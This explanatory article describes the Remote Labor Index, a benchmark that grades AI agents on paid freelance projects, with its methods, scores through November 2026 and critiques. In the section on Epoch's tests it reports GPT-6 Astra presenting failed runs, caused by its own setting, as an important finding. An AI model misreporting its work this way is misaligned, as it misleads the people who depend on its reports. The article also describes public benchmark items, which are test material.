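# The Remote Labor Index: measuring AI automation with paid freelance projects

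## How the index is built and graded

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is a benchmark for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of 240 freelance projects that human professionals have already completed. Each project is given to an AI agent, a model that works through many steps using tools such as a command line or a desktop. Human evaluators decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's, and the main score is the share of projects that pass. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit research organization, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, released the index in October 2025. The best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects at launch, and scores have risen steeply since.

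By 2025, AI models did well on exams of academic knowledge and on tests of particular skills, such as fixing software bugs or browsing the web. In *Remote Labor Index*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) argued that these scores gave little insight into automation because real remote work is more complex and far more varied than the tests. The most similar earlier benchmark was OpenAI's GDPval, which covered tasks from a wide range of professions. Models had already come close to human experts on it, which Mazeika and colleagues took as a sign that AI could help people with parts of their work. The result did not show whether an agent could complete an entire commissioned job. CAIS wrote in its AI Safety Newsletter that the older benchmarks measured useful capabilities but not "how AIs can affect the economy."

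Freelance work suits the index because each job comes with a clear brief, a price and a finished product. Scale AI said in its launch announcement that the index tests whether an AI can complete a freelance project from start to finish, rather than help with parts of it.

### What a project contains

In one of the 240 projects, a client needed animations to market a new earbud design. The brief, or written description of the work, lists four features to show: silicone tips, a stem that swaps out for a replaceable battery, a sleek charging case, and a decal that marks left and right. The client wanted five short clips and let the freelancer decide how to divide the features among them. The brief comes with five images as input files. Three show the earbuds from the back, front and top, one shows how the battery comes out, and one shows the case. The deliverables, or files the freelancer must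 hand over, are the five clips in MP4 format and 3D models of the earbuds and the case.

The third part of the project is the human deliverable, the clips and models the freelancer produced. Evaluators use it as their reference, but the agent gets only the brief and the input files. The freelancer reported 60 hours of work, according to *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research institute Epoch AI.

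Other projects need much less specialist software. In one, the client supplied a single spreadsheet of data from the World Happiness Report and wanted an interactive dashboard with a world map that shades each country by its happiness score and a second chart that highlights whichever country the reader selects on the map. A programmer can do all of that in code, whereas making the earbuds clips requires building a 3D object, animating it and closely inspecting how it looks.

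The earbuds project is one of ten public projects. Center for AI Safety's *The RLI public set* has a folder for each, with the brief, the inputs and the human deliverable. CAIS and Scale AI keep the other 230 private so that AI developers cannot train on them, even by accident, and say that all official scores are based on the private set. But the published percentages fit a total of 240 better. The 8.33% on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard matches 20 projects out of 240, but does not match any whole number of projects out of 230. The public projects therefore seem to count as well.

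### Where the projects came from

Mazeika and colleagues started from the 64 job categories on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. They removed those that would not fit a standardized test, leaving 43 by the paper's main count and 45 by its appendix, and posted a job ad for each remaining category. They recruited 358 freelancers, who on average had worked 2,341 hours and earned $23,364 on Upwork, and collected 550 past projects from them. They paid $15 to $200, $41 on average, for a copy of each project.

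The paper lists 207 projects from this route, 7 from commissions and from kinds of work outside Upwork's categories, and 33 from digital work that the team found online and used with the creator's permission. These counts add up to 247, but the final set has 240 projects. A last round of removals, which the paper mentions without a number, may explain the difference.

Most of the exclusion rules follow from the format, in which an agent receives everything at once and an evaluator judges the result in one sitting. This format rules out work that depends on talking to the client, such as tutoring, or on a team, such as project management. It also rules out physical labor, open-ended contractor roles and testing a client's live website. The index excludes search-engine optimization because its results take time to judge, desktop applications because evaluators could not open them in the web-based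 viewer they use for grading, and most legal work because of privacy concerns.

Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of the projects, so including them would have added little information. They applied this rule only to whole categories and did not remove individual projects from other categories just because a model had solved them. Still, excluding these categories lowers the scores.

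The team then reviewed and cleaned the projects it had bought. Reviewers checked that the brief and input files were enough to do the job, asked freelancers for missing material, blurred clients' faces, and replaced real company names and logos with invented ones. They organized every brief into the same three parts (work description, provided material, and deliverables) while staying close to the client's wording. The final 240 projects cover 23 of the 64 categories. Accounting and electrical engineering passed the category filter but are not in the final list. The largest categories include video and animation, 3D modeling, graphic design, game development, audio, and architecture.

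The typical project is a day or two of work for modest pay, and a small number of very large ones pull the averages up:

| | Mean | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the human professional | 28.9 hours | 11.5 hours | 450 hours |
| Price | $632.60 | $200 | $22,500 |

Dividing the mean project price by the mean completion time gives roughly $22 an hour. The mean time is close to what Mazeika and colleagues found in a sample of 275 completed Upwork jobs.

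Freelancers reported the price and completion time of their own projects. The price is either what the client paid or the freelancer's estimate of a fair price for redoing the work from scratch. Where someone gave a range, the team took the midpoint. Prices are available for 95% of projects and times for 84%. Brand and Burnham acknowledged that these reports may be biased but were somewhat reassured by the close match between times and prices (a correlation of 0.785 on logarithmic scales). This is a weak check, because the same person usually supplied both figures and could easily have exaggerated both.

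### How evaluators decide

An agent gets one attempt at each project. It receives the brief, the input files and a list of the file formats that the evaluators' viewer can display, and its instructions include the line "Do not ask any questions." Mazeika and colleagues did not prescribe a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and a working environment. In 2025, computer-use agents had a default limit of one hour per project. By July 2026 the limit was 24 hours, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

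The evaluators are trained workers and subject experts. For the earbuds project, an evaluator would read the brief, watch the freelancer's clips, look at the freelancer's 3D models, and then open the agent's versions of the same files. The evaluator gives one of three marks and writes a justification:

1. The AI deliverable does not satisfy the brief as well as the human deliverable, or its quality is much lower, and a reasonable client would not accept it as the commissioned work.
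2. The AI deliverable satisfies the brief as well as the human deliverable, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The AI deliverable earns a 2 and is also better overall than the human deliverable.

A 2 or a 3 counts as success. Three evaluators mark the work independently and the majority decides.

The phrase "reasonable client" is meant to keep evaluators' personal taste out of the grading. Evaluators learn from videos and written guides to picture someone who has commissioned the work and needs to use it. They also learn to allow what the training materials call a zone of acceptable error, meaning that if the freelancer's version has a minor flaw or lacks a non-critical component, the agent's version may have the same fault without penalty. Work can therefore pass with flaws if a client would have accepted it. The training also covers common AI faults, such as garbled text inside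 images and objects whose appearance changes from one file to the next.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, which are checklists of requirements for each project. They found that an agent could satisfy the checklist and still produce work below professional standard, especially in design. For example, a checklist for the happiness dashboard can easily cover whether the map displays a country's exact score when the cursor passes over it, but the client's request for an intuitive design that fits the theme of happiness is much harder to break into items. The team therefore chose a single overall judgment, like those reviewers make about scientific papers and grant applications.

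The drawback of this choice is that the grades depend heavily on the evaluators' discretion. Brand and Burnham pointed out that outsiders know little about what leads evaluators to think like a paying customer rather than react to superficial qualities of the work. The training materials partly explain this, but no actual client confirms the evaluators' verdicts.

Evaluators were asked to spend at most 20 minutes on each evaluation and took 11.4 on average, even though the projects often took a professional days. Evaluations were this short partly because evaluators may stop and fail a deliverable as soon as they find a flaw that makes it unusable, and in 2025 such flaws were usually easy to spot. Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluations to take longer, and evaluators to disagree more often, as AI work improved.

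Evaluators in the original study agreed 94.4% of the time. Because nearly all deliverables failed, this rate is little evidence that evaluators could identify the rare successes. Two people who each passed 2.5% of deliverables at random would agree in about 95% of cases.

Two audits checked the evaluators' verdicts more directly. To find false positives (work that evaluators wrongly passed), the team rechecked every AI deliverable with a passing verdict, which was feasible because there were so few. To find false negatives, two of the paper's co-authors graded a random AI deliverable from each of 50 random projects. They found no case in which evaluators had wrongly preferred the human version. Zero errors in 50 means, with 95% confidence, a false-negative rate of at most 5.8%. This supports the broad finding that agents failed most projects, but it is less reassuring about the exact launch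 scores, because that upper limit is more than twice the best score.

People still do the grading. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. On the two newest models in the trial, it reported more than double the success rate that human evaluators found. CAIS blamed the judge's limited ability to use professional software. One agent had submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to open and inspect the model to catch that.

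### The four metrics

The **automation rate** is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the AI deliverable at least as good as the human one. A deliverable that falls just short counts the same as no deliverable, so the rate can stay near zero even as agents get noticeably better.

The **Elo score**, which takes its name from the rating system in chess, picks up that kind of progress. Evaluators look at two agents' deliverables for the same project, with the human deliverable as a reference, and say which is closer to being acceptable and which has the higher overall quality. The first answer counts unless both agents have succeeded, in which case quality decides. A statistical procedure then combines these preferences with the comparisons against humans and assigns each agent a number, such that

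odds that A beats B = 10^((Elo of A − Elo of B) / 400)

A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1 of winning a comparison, and a lead of 200 means odds of about 3 to 1. The human baseline is set at 1,000, and an agent can score above it. These comparisons are harder to make than pass-or-fail judgments. Evaluators gave the same answer 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance, though they directly contradicted each other in only 5.9% of cases. Some pairs of agents were compared on as few as ten projects, so small gaps in Elo deserve little weight.

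**Dollars earned** is the total price of the projects that an agent completed successfully, based on what the freelancers received, or would have charged, for the same work. The agent itself is not paid. The maximum is $143,991. The most expensive project accounts for about 16% of that total, so success or failure on it would change the figure more than dozens of ordinary projects combined.

**Autoflation** measures how far the cost of the whole bundle of projects falls when a buyer uses the cheapest method that succeeds on each one. It resembles a price index, which tracks the cost of a fixed basket of goods:

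autoflation = 1 − Σ min(human cost, cheapest successful AI cost) / Σ human cost

The sums run over all projects with a known price. Where no agent succeeds, the AI cost is infinite and the human cost stands.

Suppose there are only three projects, for which professionals charged $100, $200 and $700, and an AI agent completes only the first, for $5. The automation rate is one in three, or 33%. Dollars earned are $100 out of a possible $1,000. The cheapest way to get all three projects done now costs $5 + $200 + $700 = $905, so autoflation is 1 − 905/1,000, or 9.5%. If the agent had instead completed only the $700 project for $5, the automation rate would still be 33%, but dollars earned would be $700 and autoflation 69.5%.

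Unlike the other measures, autoflation also pools all the agents and uses the cheapest success from any of them for each project. If the projects and prices are fixed, adding a new model can raise autoflation but not lower it. Scale AI's leaderboard lists a related figure, "Cost Savings", which averages the percentage saved on each project. In the first version of the example, the savings would be 95%, 0% and 0%, which average about 32%, more than three times the autoflation figure.

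The autoflation formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts. If the agent had also spent $5 on each of the two projects it got wrong, the result would still be 9.5%. That spending was small at launch, when an AI deliverable cost $2.34 on average to generate. The formula also leaves out the larger cost of checking which deliverables are usable, which a buyer would have to do. In the RLI, checking each deliverable takes three evaluators about half an hour of combined time.

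## What AI agents have scored since October 2025

Six AI agents took the test for the October 2025 launch, and none completed more than six of the 240 projects. Mazeika and colleagues reported these results, from which the project counts follow (2.5% of 240 is six):

| Agent | Developer | Automation rate | Projects completed | Elo score | Dollars earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | Butterfly Effect | 2.5% | 6 | 509 | $1,720 |
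| Grok 4 | xAI | 2.1% | 5 | 468 | $858 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.1% | 5 | 441 | $1,280 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 1.7% | 4 | 436 | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | 1.3% | 3 | 454 | $520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 0.8% | 2 | 411 | $210 |

Every agent's Elo score is far below the human baseline of 1,000. Manus's score of 509 implies odds of about 17 to 1 against it in a comparison with the professional's work. The agents' scores are much closer to one another, and the 98-point gap between Manus and Gemini 2.5 Pro implies odds of less than 2 to 1.

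Mazeika and colleagues saw steady progress in the Elo ranking, with newer models generally above older ones. The ranking only partly supports this, because Manus produced most of its deliverables in June 2025 but ranked above GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September.

Manus earned 1.2% of the $143,991 available, about half the share of projects it completed. Its six successful projects were worth about $287 each on average, below the index's mean of $633 but above its median of $200. The paper lists the same earnings, $858, for Grok 4, which completed five projects, and for a second GPT-5 run, which completed only two. This may be a coincidence or an error.

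### Where the first agents failed and succeeded

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' written justifications from roughly 400 evaluations into four kinds of fault, and a single deliverable could have several:

| Fault | Share of AI deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupted, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

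The poor-quality work included childlike drawings made of basic geometric shapes and voice-overs that sounded robotic. Some web games worked, but their graphics were well below a professional standard. The incomplete deliverables included videos that ran for 8 seconds when the client had wanted 8 minutes. The inconsistencies often came from image generators; for example, a house changed its appearance from one 3D view to the next. Evaluators also rejected GPT-5's product animations for the earbuds project.

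Many of these faults would be obvious to anyone who opened the files before sending them. Mazeika and colleagues attributed many failures to the agents' inability to check and fix their own work, especially when they had to look at it or interact with it, as in architecture and game development.

Most of the few successes were jobs that an agent could do by writing text or code, or by using a sound or image generator. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and joined voice-overs to intro and outro music. They also did well on some reports, web scraping, logos and advertisements. Manus, for example, completed two Halloween-themed Facebook ads for a food company's sale, and Sonnet 4.5 completed an interactive data visualization that required only code.

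### The rise to 15.8% in July 2026

Scores rose slowly at first. On Scale AI's leaderboard, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25%, no better than ChatGPT agent at launch. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 2.5% and an updated Manus 2.92%. Two Anthropic models did somewhat better. Opus 4.5 scored 3.75%, and Opus 4.6, running in the company's Claude Cowork scaffold, scored 4.17%, or ten projects, four more than the top agent at launch.

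The first large rise came in July 2026, when CAIS published results for three newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%, and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 15.8%. Fable 5's score, the new best, was more than six times the best score at launch and nearly four times that of Opus 4.6.

Some sources give Fable 5 a higher score, 16.1%. Clark (2026) reported it in *Import AI 464*, a newsletter issue of July 6. An extract from the CAIS post on the website Human Progress has the same number, which shows that CAIS itself first published 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese technology news report of July 12, explains the figure by reporting that US export controls interrupted the evaluation after Fable 5 had attempted 218 of the 240 projects. CAIS said that the 22 missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, and that Fable 5 would still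 have scored 14.6% if it had failed all of them.

The arithmetic supports this account. Thirty-five successes out of 218 give 16.1%, and the same 35 out of 240 give 14.6%. The current 15.8% corresponds to 38 out of 240, which CAIS would have found if it ran the other 22 projects later and Fable 5 completed three of them. According to notices on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page, access to Fable 5 was interrupted and later restored, which would have made those runs possible. The small correction does not change the ranking.

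In one of the projects that CAIS chose to illustrate the July results, a client wanted a new version of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone (a pointed oval) in place of the rectangular emerald-cut one. The freelancer had to deliver a 3D model and photorealistic pictures of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold, working from a single image that combined a reference photo with a table of specifications. CAIS judged Fable 5's ring much better than anything earlier AI agents had produced. But on closer inspection, the prongs that hold the stone had a crude rounded shape that a professional would not have delivered.

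The other was a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a recorded voice-over that was the only input file. The brief asked for simple, flat-style animation that explained the company's process and built trust in the brand. Mazeika and colleagues' launch examples included a failed attempt by Gemini 2.5 Pro at a very similar brief. The 2026 models produced animation that was smoother, looked noticeably better, and matched the timing of the voice-over more closely.

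CAIS said a client would not have accepted the ring, the advertisement, or its third example (a floor plan and bathroom design) as finished work, so none of the three counts toward Fable 5's 15.8%. Agents were therefore improving on projects they still failed, and the automation rate does not show that improvement. CAIS also named some jobs that agents still could not do in July, such as transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game, even though they could finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

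### The November 2026 scores

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The company's product page for the model gives RLI scores for four models:

| Model | Developer | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 41.3% | 99 |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 21.3% | 51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 20.8% | 50 |
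| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 17.9% | 43 |

Fable 5.1 completed five more projects than Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 completed 56 more than Fable 5.1. The 41.3% may understate what the model can do, because Anthropic ran it at "high effort", which is below its maximum setting, while the other three models ran at their highest available effort.

These figures come with less information than the July ones. Anthropic does not say on the page who ran the agents or who graded their work, or give a time limit, budget or scaffold for the RLI runs. For its methods, it refers readers to the model's system card, the technical report published with a release.

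Anthropic's scores, like the earlier ones, fit a total of 240 projects better than 230, so whoever ran the tests probably used the full index, including the private projects. They would have needed cooperation from CAIS or Scale AI. CAIS said in July that Scale AI runs the manual evaluations and that anyone who wants a model evaluated should contact the company. Scale AI's evaluators may well have graded Anthropic's results in the same way, but nothing on the product page confirms this or rules it out.

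Better vision is one plausible reason for the jump, since many early failures came from agents that could not properly inspect their own work. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% on a test of reading charts without tools, compared with 44.8% for Fable 5.1. The company also describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for designing physical and on-screen objects. Chart reading cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra scored 71.0% on the same test but completed about half as many RLI projects as Fable 5.2.

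### How the test setup changed

The models were not the only thing that improved between October 2025 and July 2026. CAIS and Scale AI also gave them more time, more money and better tools:

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Manus and ChatGPT agent as their developers built them; for other models, Scale AI's computer-use scaffold or OpenHands, which works through a command line | Claude Code for Anthropic models and Codex CLI for OpenAI models, each with a tool for operating a desktop |
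| Maximum spending per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Time limit | One hour by default for the computer-use scaffold | 24 hours |
| Professional software | Varied with the scaffold | Linux desktop with over 30 applications |
| Graphics processor | None mentioned | One Nvidia A100 when a project needs it |
| Checking before submission | Sonnet 4.5 had instructions to inspect its own output | A separate critic agent reviews the work and sends it back |

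The applications in the July setup cover most of the index. They include Blender and FreeCAD for 3D work, Kdenlive for video, Audacity for sound and MuseScore for written music. An agent could use the same kind of graphical software that a freelancer would by taking a screenshot, clicking or typing, and taking another screenshot to see the result.

The critic may matter more than the larger budget. In 2025 the agents spent on average less than a tenth of their $30 cap, and no model exceeded it, so raising the cap would have done little for agents that handed in poor or unfinished work.

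CAIS found that agents overrated their own work, so it added a second agent that opens the files, compares them with the brief and criticizes them as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises until the the critic accepts the work or the budget runs out. CAIS reported that this loop improved results and made extra spending useful, but it did not publish a figure for the gain.

Fable 5 has a higher cap because it costs more per token, the unit of text that developers charge by. CAIS chose caps that most projects would not reach, so Fable 5 did not necessarily do three times as much work as the other models. But its $150 cap is not far below the $200 that the median project cost when a person did it.

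Neither the original paper nor the July update reports running an old model in the new setup or a new model in the old one, which would be needed to separate the model's contribution from the setup's. In the closest published comparison, which is much smaller, Mazeika and colleagues ran GPT-5 in two scaffolds. It completed four projects through the command line and two with the computer-use scaffold. They concluded that models could not yet take full advantage of a graphical desktop, but a difference of two projects is weak evidence for that, and the Elo scores of the two runs were only about five points apart. Scale AI also lists GPT-5.2 at two reasoning settings, with results that differ by one project.

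The July results allow a rough comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which both ran in Claude Code with the same software, time limit and critic. Fable 5 completed 38 projects and Opus 4.8 completed 20. Fable 5 had a higher spending cap, but the increase mainly offset its higher prices, so most of the gap probably came from the model. The model's effect cannot be separated from the setup's in the rise from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, because the scaffold also changed, or in the jump to 41.3%, because Anthropic's page does not describe the setup. Each score is therefore best treated as the result of a model in a particular setup.

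### How much of the difference is chance

The index has only 240 projects, so an agent's score depends partly on which projects it includes. Scale AI publishes automation rates without confidence intervals, but readers can calculate them from the project counts. The intervals below use Wilson's method, a standard formula for percentages, and treat the 240 projects as a random sample from a large pool of similar work. If the sampling were repeated many times, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the agent's true success rate on that pool.

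| Agent | Results published | Projects completed | Automation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 2 | 0.8% | 0.2% to 3% |
| Manus | October 2025 | 6 | 2.5% | 1% to 5% |
| Opus 4.6 | Before July 2026 | 10 | 4.17% | 2% to 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 15 | 6.3% | 4% to 10% |
| Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 20 | 8.3% | 5% to 13% |
| Fable 5 | July 2026 | 38 | 15.8% | 12% to 21% |
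| Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 43 | 17.9% | 14% to 23% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 50 | 20.8% | 16% to 26% |
| Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 51 | 21.3% | 17% to 27% |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 99 | 41.3% | 35% to 48% |

The launch ranking was weak evidence of which agents were better. Manus, in first place, completed only four more projects than Gemini 2.5 Pro, in last place, and their intervals overlap heavily. Overlap alone does not prove that two agents are equally good, and a direct comparison can be more precise because both attempted the same projects. But even the comparison most favorable to Manus is inconclusive. Suppose Manus completed both of Gemini's projects and four more. If the agents were equally good, each of those four would have been equally likely to favor either one, and all four would favor the same agent one time in eight.

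The same reasoning gives stronger evidence that Fable 5 is better than Opus 4.8. The evidence is weakest if the two models succeeded on entirely different projects, 38 for Fable 5 and 20 for Opus 4.8. Even then, two equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven only about one time in 40. Fable 5.2's lead of 48 projects over Opus 5.5 is far too large to be luck in the choice of projects. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by only one project, which gives no reason to rank one above the other.

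## Whether the index is a fair test of AI's ability to do remote work

The 41.3% automation rate is the share of 240 selected projects that one agent completed successfully. Treating it as an estimate of how much remote work AI can do assumes that the projects resemble remote work in general and that evaluators accept what paying clients would accept. Mazeika and colleagues defend both assumptions, with some reservations. Readers could also object that the index's design understates AI's ability, or that it overstates it.

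### The case for testing whole projects

Clients on a freelance marketplace buy finished work. A company that commissions an advertisement needs a video it can publish, and a good voice-over is of little use if the animation does not match it. Mazeika and colleagues therefore test the complete job, including how the agent uses the client's files and whether everything it delivers is consistent.

Scale AI described one such failure at the launch. A client supplied an image of a ring and wanted the diamond changed to a different cut. The agent ignored the image and submitted two generated pictures of new rings, which did not match each other. The pictures were amateurish, but better ones would also have failed because the client wanted a change to that particular ring. A test of image generation alone would not detect this problem.

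The human deliverables also support the authors' case. Clients paid for most of them, so agents are mostly judged against work that someone bought rather than against an ideal. The team kept a project only if it judged that a reasonable client would accept the professional's version.

### Reasons to think the index understates AI

The mix of projects puts AI at a disadvantage. Besides leaving out the writing categories, the index contains little conventional software work. Its final list includes web and game development, but not Upwork's categories for scripts and utilities, e-commerce, mobile apps, databases or network administration. About half of the listed categories are visual, spatial or audio work, such as animation, illustration and architecture. Early agents were especially bad at checking such work.

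Unlike a freelancer, an agent tested on the index can't ask the client about an unclear brief or revise a draft the client dislikes. Some professionals' versions also contain features that the team left out of the brief, and the team tells evaluators to ignore these. Fewer than 20 projects have special instructions of any kind, so few projects have this problem if the team caught every case.

The automation rate gives no credit for partly useful work, such as a floor plan that has one wrong dimension but could still save an architect hours of drawing. Some clients would also accept work slightly worse than the professional's if it cost a few dollars instead of $200, but such work fits neither the lowest nor the middle mark on the three-point scale.

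Evaluators also know which deliverable came from the AI, and their training draws attention to typical AI faults. This helps them catch real defects, but it may make them harsher on the AI's work than on a person's.

### Reasons to think the index overstates AI

Researchers check the briefs and fill in missing details before agents receive them. Freelancers often have to do part of this themselves, by finding out what a client wants and noticing what the client forgot to send. The index therefore tests how well agents produce the work more than how well they clarify what the client needs.

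Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could score 100% and still do worse than people on work the index excludes, such as jobs that depend on a client or a team. Hinchcliffe (2026), an industry analyst, makes a similar point about the 41.3% in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, an article about the November scores. Hinchcliffe considers the rise strategically important but notes that the sample of tasks was restricted, that the test conditions were particular, and that the index does not cover the legal, institutional and social sides of employment.

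Evaluators also never have to use the work they approve. In a web-based viewer, they may miss a wrong measurement that a builder would discover when working from the floor plan, or a flaw in a 3D model that a jeweler would discover when casting the ring.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) provide some evidence for this view in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They gave AI models tasks that staff at the research institute Epoch AI do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected the models' work on every task or sent it back for revision. On the RLI, Fable 5.1 passed on 17.9% of projects and GPT-6 Astra on 20.8%.

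Some of their mistakes were serious. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that the newer models did not meet Epoch's standard either. None of the six models in that report met it, including the two in the title.

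These results do not show that 41.3% is wrong. Epoch's tasks come from a single organization, and meeting every requirement on a list is a stricter test than satisfying a client who tolerates minor flaws. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, which lowers the scores, as the RLI's exclusion of writing does. But Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on tasks that required judgment or picking up patterns from examples. If that holds for freelance work, agents would probably do worse with clients' original, vaguer briefs than with cleaned-up ones.

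### How closely the projects resemble freelance work

Mazeika and colleagues describe the index as "highly representative" of remote knowledge work and support this with two comparisons to Upwork. One is that RLI projects closely match 275 Upwork jobs in average completion time. Those jobs came from only 60 freelancers, and one person's jobs tend to be alike, so the sample is less informative than 275 unrelated jobs would be. A similar average completion time also does not show that the kinds of work are similar.

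The other comparison is by type of work. Mazeika and colleagues had an AI model sort RLI briefs into software, research and writing, and everything else. For Upwork, they applied the same instructions to the names of its categories without counting the jobs in each, so a category with a handful of jobs had the same weight as one with thousands.

Counting categories instead of jobs can understate software's share of the work. If a marketplace had only two categories, web development with 900 jobs and chemical engineering with 100, software would be half of the work counted by category but 90% counted by job. According to the paper's appendix, the real distribution of Upwork jobs is more skewed toward software than the one in the comparison. The "everything else" class is also very broad, running from animation to bookkeeping, so a match on that class would not show that the index has the right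 amount of animation.

The comparisons show that the RLI covers a wider range of freelance work than earlier benchmarks, but not that it contains each kind in the proportion that clients buy. The team's method of finding projects did not ensure this either. The team posted one ad per category and bought past work from freelancers who were willing to sell it and had the right to do so. It chose the projects it found online as examples of high quality, which may make the professional's version unusually hard to match. The confidence intervals for the scores cover only the sampling error from drawing 240 projects from a pool of similar work, not any of these problems.

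The effect of a missing kind of work on the automation rate depends on how common it is and how well AI does it:

adjusted rate = (1 − w) × r + w × s

Here r is the automation rate on the index, w is the missing work's share of all remote work, and s is AI's success rate on the missing work. The shares and success rates in these examples are invented for illustration. If the excluded writing makes up 10% of remote work and AI succeeds on 80% of it, the launch score of 2.5% becomes 0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 80%, or about 10%. In the second case, work with clients or teams makes up 30% of remote work and AI can do none of it. The table shows both cases and their combination.

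| Work added to the index | Launch score | November 2026 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 41.3% |
| Writing: 10% of all work, AI does 80% of it | 10.3% | 45.2% |
| Work with clients or teams: 30% of all work, AI does none of it | 1.8% | 28.9% |
| Both | 9.5% | 32.8% |

At launch, including writing in the index would have quadrupled the score, while including client and team work would have lowered it by less than one percentage point. The launch score was therefore much more likely to understate AI's ability than to overstate it. By November, including writing would add about four points, but including client and team work would subtract more than twelve. As scores rise, leaving out client and team work, which AI does badly, affects the score more than leaving out writing.

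### Why GDPval gave such different results

In 2025, no agent passed more than 2.5% of RLI projects, but models were already close to human experts on OpenAI's GDPval, which Patwardhan and colleagues published that year. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ in several ways.

GDPval concentrates on work that models can do mainly by reading, searching, writing and coding. Mazeika and colleagues gave writing, web search and administrative work as examples. The few RLI projects that agents completed at launch included similar work, such as reports and web scraping. RLI projects also take professionals more than twice as long on average as tasks in the earlier benchmarks in the paper's comparison, and involve more files in more formats.

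Longer projects with more parts give an agent more opportunities to fail. In one RLI project, a client wanted a bathroom redesigned and an apartment laid out. The brief required six furniture layouts and three bathroom designs, each with a materials board and at least three rendered views. It also required separate plans for the lighting, toilet installation, electrical equipment and floor finishes, along with 3D source files and a clean tracing of the official floor plan. Suppose a job has ten essential parts and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The agent would score 90% on a benchmark that tested the parts separately, but it would complete the whole job only 35% of the time (0.9^10).

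The two benchmarks differ less in their grading than in their tasks. Both compare an AI's work with a professional's and give credit for a tie. But GDPval's graders are experts in the occupation who do not know which version came from the AI, whereas RLI's evaluators do know and must also decide whether a client would accept the work. These differences could lower RLI scores somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain most of the gap. Many early RLI deliverables were unfinished or would not open, and would have failed under either system. Measuring exactly how much of the gap comes from the tasks and how much from the grading would require putting the same deliverables through both systems.

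New benchmarks are still compared with GDPval in late 2026, but its choice of tasks has critics. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) called it one of the few benchmarks that try to be comprehensive, but argued that it was a mistake to select fields by their share of the economy or from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Their benchmark, GDPx, covers fields where they expect the most capable models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and finance. It leaves out government and real estate, because they think many ordinary tasks are not worth the price of the best models.

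Mazeika and colleagues rejected O*NET for a different reason. Its most detailed activities include items as general as reading materials to decide what to do, so a benchmark could cover many of them without covering much remote work. The three benchmarks therefore sample different things: kinds of freelance project, occupations weighted by the economy, and high-value technical work. A model may rank differently on each, and a sample suited to tracking frontier models may not show how much freelance work AI can do.

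### The automated judge trial

The automation rate also depends on the people who grade the work. Human grading is slow and expensive, and Scale AI lists this as a limitation because it makes it hard to test new agents often. CAIS built an automated judge in 2026 to try to avoid this problem.

CAIS first calibrated the judge on deliverables from Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human evaluators had passed 3.3% of these, and CAIS set a single threshold so that the judge passed about the same share. It then applied the judge, with the threshold unchanged, to two newer models:

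| Deliverables from | Human evaluators | Automated judge | Judge's rate divided by human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% | About 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 |

For GPT-5.5, the judge's rate corresponds to 43 projects, while human evaluators passed 15. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar overestimates, so the choice of threshold does not explain the result.

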